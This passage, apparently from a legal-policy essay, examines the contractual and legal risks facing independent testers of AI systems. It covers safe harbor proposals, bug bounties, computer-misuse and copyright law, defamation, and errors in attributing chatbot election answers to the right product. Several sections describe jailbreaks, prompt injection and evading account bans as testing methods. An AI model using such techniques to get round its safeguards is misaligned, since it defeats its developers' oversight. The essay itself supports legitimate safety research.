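The usual penalty is loss of access. Anthropic says it may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Warnings are a recent addition, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Probably few of those users were researchers, but at that volume a person is unlikely to consider the purpose behind every suspicious account.

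OpenAI may suspend an account for a breach, or because it decides that someone's use could cause "risk or harm" to the company, its users or anyone else. Both companies have an appeals process. In Europe, OpenAI prohibits "manifestly unfounded" submissions.

A suspension can affect more than the person who ran the test. When a university buys access from OpenAI for its staff, the university is the customer and is responsible for everything that happens under its account. If one user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the university to suspend that person. It may also suspend the university's access if the university has breached the agreement, without notice where reasonably necessary. A psychology department could lose access because of a jailbreaking study in computer science. A separate account and payment card for each risky project would limit the damage, provided the registration details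 are true. The tester should also store every prompt and answer outside the account as the work proceeds.

A contract claim is less likely but could be more expensive. Contract damages normally compensate for loss that the breach caused. For most tests that loss is small, since an API customer has paid for each answer. A developer might prove the cost of staff time investigating a suspicious account, or of the computing used by a script on a flat-rate subscription. It would struggle to recover the profits it lost when customers read the results and left, because it would have to show that they left because the tester broke a rule, and the more natural explanation is that the product had a fault. A larger claim becomes plausible if the tester published a working attack that forced emergency repairs, or passed the outputs to a rival for training.

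The contracts also affect how much a developer could collect from a tester. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A tester who had spent $2,000 in that time would owe at most $2,000 for most breaches. But the cap doesn't cover wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate jailbreak qualifies. The caps in the consumer terms protect only the companies. Anthropic's also require users to cover the company's losses, including reasonable legal fees, from any breach or "alleged breach".

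OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case, but keeps the right to ask a court to stop unauthorised use. A court order could end a study halfway through. The cost of defending even a weak claim might make a small group withdraw its findings. Computer-misuse law, not the contract, determines whether a breach of terms can also be a crime.

### Midjourney and Reid Southen

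The best-known suspensions involve Midjourney, a company whose system generates images from text. Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen tested whether the system would reproduce copyrighted work. In 2024, he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, write that Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or justification.

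Southen needed only a subscription and some prompts, and the images were his evidence. The suspensions couldn't undo that evidence, but they made further testing harder. Midjourney gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it difficult to open a new account. Most academic groups could afford this, but a freelance artist may not be able to. The same blocks would stop anyone from checking whether the next version still copied films.

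Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues report no lawsuit against Southen, and it is hard to see how one would have succeeded. If a film studio sued Midjourney over such images, Southen's test might have alerted the studio, but the liability would come from how Midjourney had built and sold its system.

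The paper does not include Midjourney's account of the suspensions, so it is possible that an automated rule caught Southen's prompts without anyone at the company knowing who he was. That would make the suspensions less sinister, but it would also mean that a tester can lose access without the company judging the research.

### The safe harbor proposals of 2024

Southen's case was one of several that motivated the March 2024 safe harbor paper. A safe harbor is a promise that good-faith research won't lead to legal action or loss of access. The researchers compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected good-faith research. The existing safe harbors mainly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion"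 to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, though the scope remained unclear.

Enforcement was just as uneven. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect those involved. They added that some researchers chose milder tests to avoid trouble. That evidence came from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others were deterred from doing it at all, and may understate the problem.

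The paper proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor, and an accompanying open letter urged companies to adopt both. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting faults, and would waive any terms that forbade their work. Researchers would report faults promptly, respect privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer couldn't be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts by having an independent party either approve researchers in advance or review suspensions afterward. Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing an account.

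### What has changed since

Companies have since adopted parts of the legal proposal, mostly through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting faults. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs such programmes for other organisations, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim. HackerOne adds in its guidance that the organisation shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively. This addresses one of the main complaints from 2024.

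The framework protects researchers only when they test systems owned or controlled by an organisation that has adopted it. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but customers choose whether to enable the AI safe harbor, so Anthropic's customer status doesn't by itself show that the safe harbor covers Claude. Adopting it doesn't widen the list of systems open to testing, and the published commitments don't include keeping a researcher's account open.

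HackerOne's guidance also limits good-faith security research to work done to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, with results used mainly to promote security or safety. The AI framework is broader and covers unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safety measures. Even so, a study of whether a model copies artists' work, or whether one company's legal assistant is better than another's, fits awkwardly into a scheme designed for security.

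OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It pays for faults that don't count as ordinary security flaws, particularly in agents. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Researchers can also report leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans or controls on automation.

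The programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to join. Prompt injections must work at least half the time to qualify, which excludes an attack that succeeds once in ten attempts but could still harm many people if it reached enough users. Other faults may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a discrete step to fix them. The second condition suits a software bug, but a tendency to give worse medical advice to poorer patients may have no single fix. The programme's scope covers what OpenAI will pay for, and work outside it isn't automatically a breach. But OpenAI's usage policies still ban unsolicited safety testing, so that work has little protection.

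Anthropic similarly lets researchers apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. Such programmes help specialists whose legitimate work triggers a block, but they are little use to someone studying how the standard safeguards affect ordinary customers.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive subjects, under ethical oversight. It would cover more of the social and behavioural work that bug bounties leave out.

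### Whether registration works for covert tests

Developers' best argument for these clauses is that testers and abusers can look identical in the logs. A researcher checking whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent sends the same words as someone who wants to make one, and gets the same answer if the safeguard fails. A developer can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because abusers would soon make the same claim. Even a sincere researcher may store dangerous answers carelessly.

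Longpre and colleagues accept that the hard part of a technical safe harbor is telling good-faith research from misuse. They mainly propose registering researchers in advance through trusted universities or nonprofits. Each institution would approve its own researchers, and the developer could trace any misuse to the institution through its API keys. The University of Michigan set a precedent by acting as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data. The arrangement suits an open study of a model's abilities, where it doesn't matter much if the developer knows who is running it.

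Registration works poorly for covert tests. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company would notice an ordinary customer planning an attack. If the company knows that the account belongs to a researcher, it may watch the account more closely or exempt it from suspension. In a test like the GAO's, a suspension is itself a result. Registration would protect the tester's account, but the tester could no longer tell how the company treats an ordinary customer.

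Review after suspension works better, because the developer treats the account like any other until the test is over. The tester then has to prove that the research was planned beforehand, since an abuser could invent a study once caught. A university could keep a dated record of the questions, the accounts used and the plan for handling dangerous answers, and release it to an independent reviewer if the developer closed an account. The developer could still block any harmful answer and suspend any account during the test. It would only have to agree to restore access afterwards, which seems a small concession.

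The legal promise does not require researchers to register, because it can depend on how they behave instead of who they are. However, the usual condition that testers report each fault promptly would have to change, because the first report would reveal a covert study. For most faults, it would be enough to report when data collection ends, but testers would still have to promptly report anything that puts people in immediate danger.

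Appeals are still too slow for some studies. If a study of AI answers about an election loses its accounts a week before polling day, a successful appeal a month later helps little. A tester with a fixed deadline could spread the work among several staff members using their own genuine accounts, but even that is risky because Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, and a covert test depends on the developer not recognising it.

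## Legal exposure beyond the contract

A developer that sues only for breach of contract will rarely recover much. Other laws carry heavier penalties, and some apply even to a tester who never accepted any terms. Computer-misuse statutes can make it a crime to access a system in certain ways, copyright law restricts bypassing digital locks, and defamation law applies to whatever the tester publishes. Most leading cases concern things like police databases, job sites and loudspeakers, so applying them to a chatbot involves some guesswork. A general account of the law can't replace advice from a lawyer who has seen the study plan.

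### Computer misuse in the United States

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Some prosecutors and companies used to argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorised access. On that reading, a tester who asked ChatGPT a question its terms prohibited would have committed a federal offence.

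The Supreme Court rejected most of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had permission to use the database, but not for private gain. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed authorised access only when they obtain information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. An improper purpose is not enough. By the same logic, customers who send prompts through their own accounts and read the answers are using only the part of the system open to them, even if the terms forbid those prompts.

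A footnote left open whether a contract can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password. A federal trial court in Washington had faced that question a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Computer scientists wanted to create false profiles of job-seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. Judge John Bates held that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the Act. This is probably the closest precedent for a covert test of an AI system, but other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

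A tester faces more legal risk once the developer has directly told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had collected data from Facebook with users' permission, and it continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that its access from then on was unauthorised, though breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. It is unclear exactly how much of that decision still holds after *Van Buren*, but a tester who opens a new account after a ban looks more like Power Ventures than like an ordinary customer who breaks the terms.

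It is harder to say whether a jailbreak counts as hacking. If a jailbreak gets a model to write a recipe for a poison, the model has generated new text for someone who had permission to use it, and no protected file has been exposed. But if a prompt makes an agent hand over another customer's documents, the user has obtained files that were plainly off limits. System prompts fall somewhere in between, because the developer hides them from users but supplies them to the model in every conversation. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products, meaning that the newspaper had used prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit and did not bring a hacking claim.

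The US Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in May 2022 by directing federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defines this as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Tests for bias or accuracy fit that definition poorly. A model that gives worse advice to renters with foreign names or states the wrong polling date has a serious fault, but few engineers would call it a security flaw.

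Most such tests don't need to meet the security definition, because the policy separately directs prosecutors not to treat a breach of terms as hacking. One of its examples is a fictional account on a hiring, housing or rental website. A bias researcher needs the definition only if the study involves getting past a real barrier. In 2024 the department's computer-crime section also supported legal protection for good-faith research into biased and harmful AI outputs, which suggests that federal prosecutors aren't looking for such cases. But the department can change its policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. California's computer-crime statute lets companies sue without showing a $5,000 loss.

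### Computer misuse in Britain and Germany

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is, as written, broader than the American law. It is an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use a computer with intent to access programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution need not show that the person broke through a barrier or did any damage. In *ex parte Allison*, a 1999 extradition case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts was not permission to view others. No British ruling addresses as clearly as *Sandvig* whether breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorised. A tester with a valid account has a good argument that it doesn't, but one who has read the terms, as a responsible tester should, will struggle to claim ignorance of them.

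The Act has long had no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government planned to create one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Such a defence would help someone who discovers that an agent leaks passwords much more than someone studying whether a chatbot treats patients differently depending on their accent or income.

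In Germany, section 202a of the criminal code punishes people who overcome special protection to obtain data not meant for them, with up to three years in prison. Ordinary prompts from the tester's own account appear safe because they don't overcome any protection. But German courts have treated very weak protection as enough. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined an IT contractor €3,000. While investigating a fault in software from a firm called Modern Solution, he had found a password stored in the program, used it to open a database containing other businesses' customer records, and exposed the problem. A higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November. The justice ministry had presented a draft exemption for security research early that month, but the governing coalition collapsed days later and parliament never voted on the draft.

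An AI tester who examines a chatbot's app may well find a key or password left in it. Reporting that it exists carries little risk, but the contractor in the Modern Solution case was convicted for logging in with one to see what it opened.

### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, bans people from bypassing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so a tester who decrypts a phone app to read the instructions inside could break this rule. A successful plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving any loss. If every jailbreak prompt counted as a separate act, a study that used 10,000 of them would face at least $2 million in damages.

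The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to cover tests of AI systems' trustworthiness, including tests for bias. The transcript of the April hearing, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), lists Longpre among the panellists. Other participants included HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research), and representatives of copyright owners and of the bodies that license disc encryption.

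The Register, Shira Perlmutter, advised against the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), and the Librarian refused it that October. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her central reason, that the harms the researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. Permission to bypass digital locks wouldn't restore an account that the developer had closed. The Office also found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. It suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to deal with the problem, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

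NTIA, which advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed. It had sent its views in September 2024, and Law360 reports that it would have supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the two differed because NTIA looks at policy, whereas the Office looks at what the statute allows it to do.

The refusal was still useful to researchers. To explain why an exemption wouldn't help, the Office had to say which research methods section 1201 restricts, and it concluded that several common ones don't violate it on their own. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists jailbreak prompts and prompt injection among them, as well as opening a new account after losing the old one because of the research. The Center runs the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for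 this clarification, so it had a reason to present the outcome as a win. But the clarification does matter, because it removes the $2 million bill for anyone who only types prompts.

Courts may give weight to the Copyright Office's reading but don't have to adopt it. The reading doesn't address computer-misuse law, under which opening a new account after a ban is still among the riskier things a tester can do. It also doesn't cover someone who breaks encryption or defeats a login system. Automated collection may be the next dispute. In late 2025 Reddit and Google each sued companies that scrape search results, arguing that evading anti-bot controls breaches section 1201. If either wins on that point, the ruling could affect testers who disguise their scripts as human visitors.

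In the new round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office issued a notice on 28 October 2026 inviting comment on ten proposed classes of exemption (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime*, describes petitions for replacement copies of films and series. None of these concerns AI research, but the two accounts don't name all ten classes, so anyone hoping to submit evidence on AI testing would need to check the notice. The Office set deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' first comments, 22 February 2027 for opponents' and 22 March for replies. The resulting exemptions would run for three years from October 2027.

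The existing exemptions from Section 1201's ban on circumvention offer AI testers limited help. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research but nothing specifically on AI testing. The exemptions for text and data mining, which cover researchers at nonprofit universities, may be more useful. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming that they let researchers bypass digital locks to compile training data for AI models. A university group could perhaps rely on them to unlock e-books and check whether a chatbot has memorised them. However, the U.S. Copyright Office's regulation, *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, lifts only the ban on the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately bans supplying circumvention tools, so a researcher with an exemption could still get into legal trouble for publishing the software used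 to bypass the locks.

### What a critical reviewer must have known

Once a tester publishes, the developer can sue for defamation or product disparagement, arguing that the findings are false. Defamation covers false statements of fact that damage the reputation of a person or company. Product disparagement covers false statements about the quality of goods. In most American states, a company claiming disparagement must prove that it lost money and that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

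The leading case on product reviews is *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984). In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". The trial judge found that they moved along the wall between the speakers, so the statement was false. He also disbelieved the engineer who defended the wording, and inferred that the engineer had known it was false. Bose won about $115,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine. It held that Bose had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the magazine had published with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Neither the judge's disbelief of the engineer nor the magazine's clumsy description of something the reviewers had heard was enough to prove this.

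The Court assumed that this standard applied to product disparagement but did not decide the point, and lower courts have mostly followed the assumption. In defamation cases, the standard protects critics of public figures, and OpenAI and Google almost certainly qualify as public figures. A small start-up might count as a private figure, in which case it could win by showing that the tester was careless.

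*Bose* therefore protects honest mistakes, such as misjudging whether an ambiguous answer was wrong. It offers little protection to a tester who learns before publication that half the answers came from a setting no customer uses, but still presents the error rate as what customers experience. Ignoring the problem is riskier after the developer has raised a specific objection, because the tester can no longer claim not to have known about it. Dated records of what the tester checked, and why the explanation seemed sound at the time, would be the best evidence in a later case.

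Describing the method carefully also helps. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued over a journal article that compared death rates among infants given rival lung treatments. The appeals court in New York declined to settle the dispute, holding that if researchers describe their data and methods accurately, their conclusions on an open scientific question are not grounds for liability. This should cover much academic evaluation of AI, where experts disagree about how to score an answer. Companies that test rivals' models for marketing have less protection, since false advertising law applies to them and doesn't require proof that they knew a claim was false.

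English defamation law puts more of the burden on the tester, who has to prove that a damaging statement is true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion or publication in the public interest. But under the Defamation Act 2013, a company must show that it has suffered, or is likely to suffer, serious financial loss. The Act also protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals unless they were made with malice, though this protection doesn't cover a report that a campaign group publishes on its own website.

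### When companies and officials go after evaluators

A company can use the courts to punish a critic without claiming defamation. In 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the site. X claimed that the group had scraped the site in breach of its terms and had used someone else's login to reach data held by an analytics firm. It did not allege that the reports were false. It demanded tens of millions of dollars, mostly for revenue lost when advertisers left after reading the reports.

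Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on a California law that lets courts dismiss weak suits over public debate early. X couldn't use a contract claim to recover for the effects of the reports without meeting the demanding tests of defamation law. Its hacking claim failed because it had not alleged the kind of technical harm to its systems that the statute covers. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so a tester should check the outcome before relying on the ruling. The reasoning about damages is the most useful part for AI evaluators, because a developer whose customers leave after a critical study would be in much the same position as X.

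In August 2024, however, a judge refused to dismiss a similar suit. Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, had reported in November 2023 that major brands' advertisements had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued in Texas for disparagement and for interfering with its contracts. It accepted that the pairings had appeared, but alleged that Media Matters had produced them by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands and refreshing the page until they came up. It also alleged that Media Matters had then made the pairings look normal. Whatever the final outcome, these allegations should worry anyone who publishes one shocking chatbot answer after a thousand attempts. Giving the number of attempts makes a report much harder to attack in this way.

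Officials can also put pressure on evaluators. The company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news websites for advertisers and others, and tests how often chatbots repeat false claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard for an inquiry into whether groups had organised advertising boycotts. The FTC also put conditions on a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard says these conditions effectively stop the merged company from using its ratings. It sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions.

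The FTC can investigate collusion among advertisers, and publishing opinions doesn't exempt a ratings company from competition law. But two rulings support NewsGuard's argument. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked a similar FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and the FTC appealed. Even a tester that would eventually win may spend months answering such a demand, and one that sells ratings to businesses can lose customers in the meantime.

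### Personal data and illegal material

A study collects personal data whenever its prompts or answers concern identifiable living people, for example when it checks whether chatbots falsely accuse named people of crimes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the tester then needs a lawful basis for keeping those answers, has to secure them, and faces stricter rules if they concern health, religion or criminal convictions. These duties apply to false answers as well as true ones. National laws relax many of them for journalism and academic work, and the EU's top court held in *Buivids* (2019) that someone who isn't a professional journalist can qualify. The exemptions vary by country, so a study run in several countries may face different rules in each. Testers can avoid most of these problems by using invented people, or the names of team members who have agreed. If they need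 other real names, they should remove them before publication, because repeating a chatbot's false accusation can also defame the person accused.

Some outputs are illegal to possess whatever the purpose. US law has no research exemption for sexual images of children, and it treats realistic AI-generated ones much like photographs. Judges have disagreed about how far the constitution protects private possession of wholly synthetic images. British law covers computer-made images that look like photographs, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting only authorised bodies test AI models for them. Nobody should run an uninvited test that tries to produce such material. When Stanford researchers searched a large image dataset for abuse material in 2023, they matched digital fingerprints and had child-protection organisations verify the results, so they didn't need to look at the pictures.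 Dangerous instructions are easier to handle. In Britain, possessing information useful to a terrorist is a crime, but academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses. A test of attack planning should therefore have a written purpose and secure storage before it begins.

### Four designs in order of risk

Testers take the least legal risk when they type ordinary prompts through their own accounts. *Van Buren* strongly suggests that such access is lawful in the United States, and testers don't bypass any digital lock. Most of the remaining exposure comes from what they publish and from any personal data in the answers.

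Sending automated prompts through a paid API adds little risk, since the developer built the API for programs to use. Running scripts against the consumer app is riskier, especially if the tester disguises them or evades a block. Heavy traffic can also slow a service down, which would let the developer allege the technical harm that X failed to allege. A tester can lower this risk by keeping the request rate modest and stopping if the developer objects in writing.

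False accounts are riskier, but how risky they are depends largely on the reason for the false name. Giving an invented customer a particular age or nationality to see whether the answers change resembles the plan that the court in *Sandvig* found lawful. Opening a new account under a false name after a ban resembles the conduct in *Power Ventures*. Using invented people to collect free credits could count as fraud, because the tester gains something of value by lying. Using forged identity documents is itself a crime in most countries, so a study that requires them needs a different design.

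Bypassing safeguards carries the most risk overall, though the risk varies widely. Under American law, a jailbreak that uses only words, sent from the tester's own account to obtain harmless proof that a filter has failed, may be no riskier than a false profile. The risk rises sharply if the tester breaks encryption, uses a found password or obtains another customer's data, because the barriers are then technical and the information is plainly off limits. A tester can often show that such a weakness exists without taking real data, for example by planting a dummy file in a second account and making the agent retrieve it. Even this may be an offence in Britain or Germany without the developer's permission, so a tester most needs to consult a lawyer before using this design.

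## Establishing which system produced the output

A tester who has dealt with the contract and the law can still test the wrong system. Attribution is the claim that a given output came from a given version and configuration of a named developer's system. The company's name on the interface is weak evidence for that claim, because one name can cover many products, versions and hosts. Meta, Thomson Reuters and Anthropic have each answered a critical study by saying that the testers used the wrong product or the wrong route to it. Each company had a point, though a narrower one than it first appears.

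### How attribution goes wrong

Probably the most common mistake is to test a model through its API and describe the result as what users of the consumer product get. In 2024 a reporter at Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, asked Claude through the API whether climate change was a hoax, and it replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". Anthropic's own chatbot rejected the idea outright when the reporter asked it the same question. Other simple questions about climate also got different answers from the two. But the consumer product won't always do better. An instruction to keep answers short could make an app drop a caveat that the API version includes, so a tester can't treat API results as a worst case.

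A missing search tool can distort test results more than a missing instruction. Without search, a model answers from training data that ends months before the test, so it may confidently give the deadline from the last election. For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic ran more than 600 election prompts and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. API customers normally have to turn search on. A tester who forgot to do so would measure the model's recall of election rules, while most app users would get an answer that drew on a search.

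Systems also change during a study. The Proof News reporter asked Claude's API whether a journalist should take a bribe to bury a story, and it declined to advise. Anthropic updated the API while the reporter was working on the article, and the newer version recommended against the bribe. A developer can also change the system prompt or a filter without changing the model's name. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's report for NPR, mentions that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice. A study that pooled answers from before and after that update would have combined results from two different systems.

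Routing is harder to detect because it can differ from one question to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began sending some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons at length. It also moved people to smaller models once they reached their usage limits. A tester who asks hundreds of questions in an afternoon is far more likely to reach such a limit than someone who asks three, so the later answers may come from a weaker model than the one the study names.

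A company that hosts someone else's model may alter it, usually to save money. Quantization stores each of the model's weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less capable. A host may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as its own, or misconfigure the software. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine hosts of Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed any technique that would change the outputs.

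A tester can also identify the right company but choose the wrong product. Meta raised this objection to the first of two election tests.

### Election answers in 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gathered more than 40 election officials and AI specialists to test five models on questions a voter might ask. The models were Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Mixtral and Meta's Llama 2, and the organisers built software that sent each question to all five models' APIs at once. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the experts rated 130 answers to 26 questions, and most of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. Llama 2 told one group that Californians could vote by text message.

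Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, said that using APIs made the analysis "meaningless". He wrote that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would use a different product, Meta AI. When Meta gave Meta AI the same prompts, most responses directed users to resources for finding official information.

Roberts's reply rebuts the claim that people who asked Meta's chatbot about voting got answers as bad as Llama 2's, since the test contained no evidence about that. It doesn't rebut the claim that Llama 2 gave wrong answers, which mattered to anyone who used the model elsewhere, such as on the chatbot sites Perplexity Labs and Poe. Meta's own check doesn't establish how accurate Meta AI was either. Roberts gave no figures, and "the majority" could mean that nearly half of the responses didn't point to an official source. His objection also didn't apply to the other four models,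 although Google and Anthropic made related points about their own APIs.

Proof News had disclosed the limitation and argued that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may often use the models without knowing it. That is a good reason to test an API, provided the conclusion is about apps built on it. Burke (2024) was less precise in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, an Associated Press story. Burke described the findings as being about popular chatbots and listed one of them as "ChatGPT-4", although the testers had reached GPT-4 through its API. Burke did explain further down that people don't use chatbots in exactly this way.

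Testing the API also couldn't show whether the companies had kept some of their promises. Google had said that it would restrict election questions in Bard, its chatbot at the time, and in its AI search results, both of which were consumer products. An API test could still show that voters using apps built on the API lacked the same protection. Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that they had not extended their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs. A regulator may find it more useful to know about this gap in protection than to know the error rate.

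The October 2026 voter study led to a milder version of the same argument. Innovating for the Public Good reported that 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, said that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active because the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

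Aciman's statement establishes less than Meta's did. It concerns only Claude, so it doesn't affect Copilot's one-in-four figure, and it applies to only part of the Claude sample. It also doesn't identify the safeguards, which would have different effects. A pop-up that sends readers to an official site may keep them from being misled, but it doesn't correct the wrong deadline in the answer. A search tool could have made the answer right. If only a pop-up was missing, the one-in-three figure is still a valid measure of accuracy and is doubtful only as an estimate of how many voters would act on a mistake.

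The nonprofit's reply would answer the objection if the two routes give equally accurate answers, because it then wouldn't matter how the testers divided their questions between them. But "comparable" could refer to accuracy, or only to general content and tone. To judge the comparison, readers would need both error rates, the dates and the number of answers. With only thirty answers from each route, for example, a large gap could easily go unnoticed. The nonprofit didn't mention the comparison in its October announcement or say which services it tested through an API. It promised the full methodology in a final report due in early November.

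### A hypothetical error rate from a mixed sample

Simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on the route. When some of a study's calls reach a different configuration from the one it names, the observed error rate r is an average of two rates:

r = (1 − q)a + qb

Here a is the error rate of the product named in the study, b is the error rate of the other configuration, and q is the share of calls that reached it.

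In a hypothetical study, 33% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but the testers then discover that half of their calls went through an API without a search tool, where 50% of the answers were wrong. The other half went through the product that people actually use, so its error rate is 16% (0.33 = 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.5), about half the study's overall rate. The split and the API's error rate are invented, so the 16% figure is not an estimate for Claude.

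The correction can also raise the product's estimated error rate. If the API had been wrong only 10% of the time, the same observed 33% would put the product's rate at 56%. A developer that dismisses API results as unrepresentative is therefore assuming that its app does better, and it should publish the figures that show this.

Testers often know q from their logs but not b. In that case, a must lie between (r − q)/(1 − q) and r/(1 − q), within the limits of 0 and 100%. In the hypothetical study, where half the calls took the wrong route, the range is 0 to 66%, so the testers have learned very little about the product. If only a tenth of the calls had taken the wrong route, the range would be about 26% to 37%, and the developer's objection would be correct but make little difference. A tester who hasn't logged the route can't calculate this range and has to run the questions again.

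### Stanford's test of legal research tools

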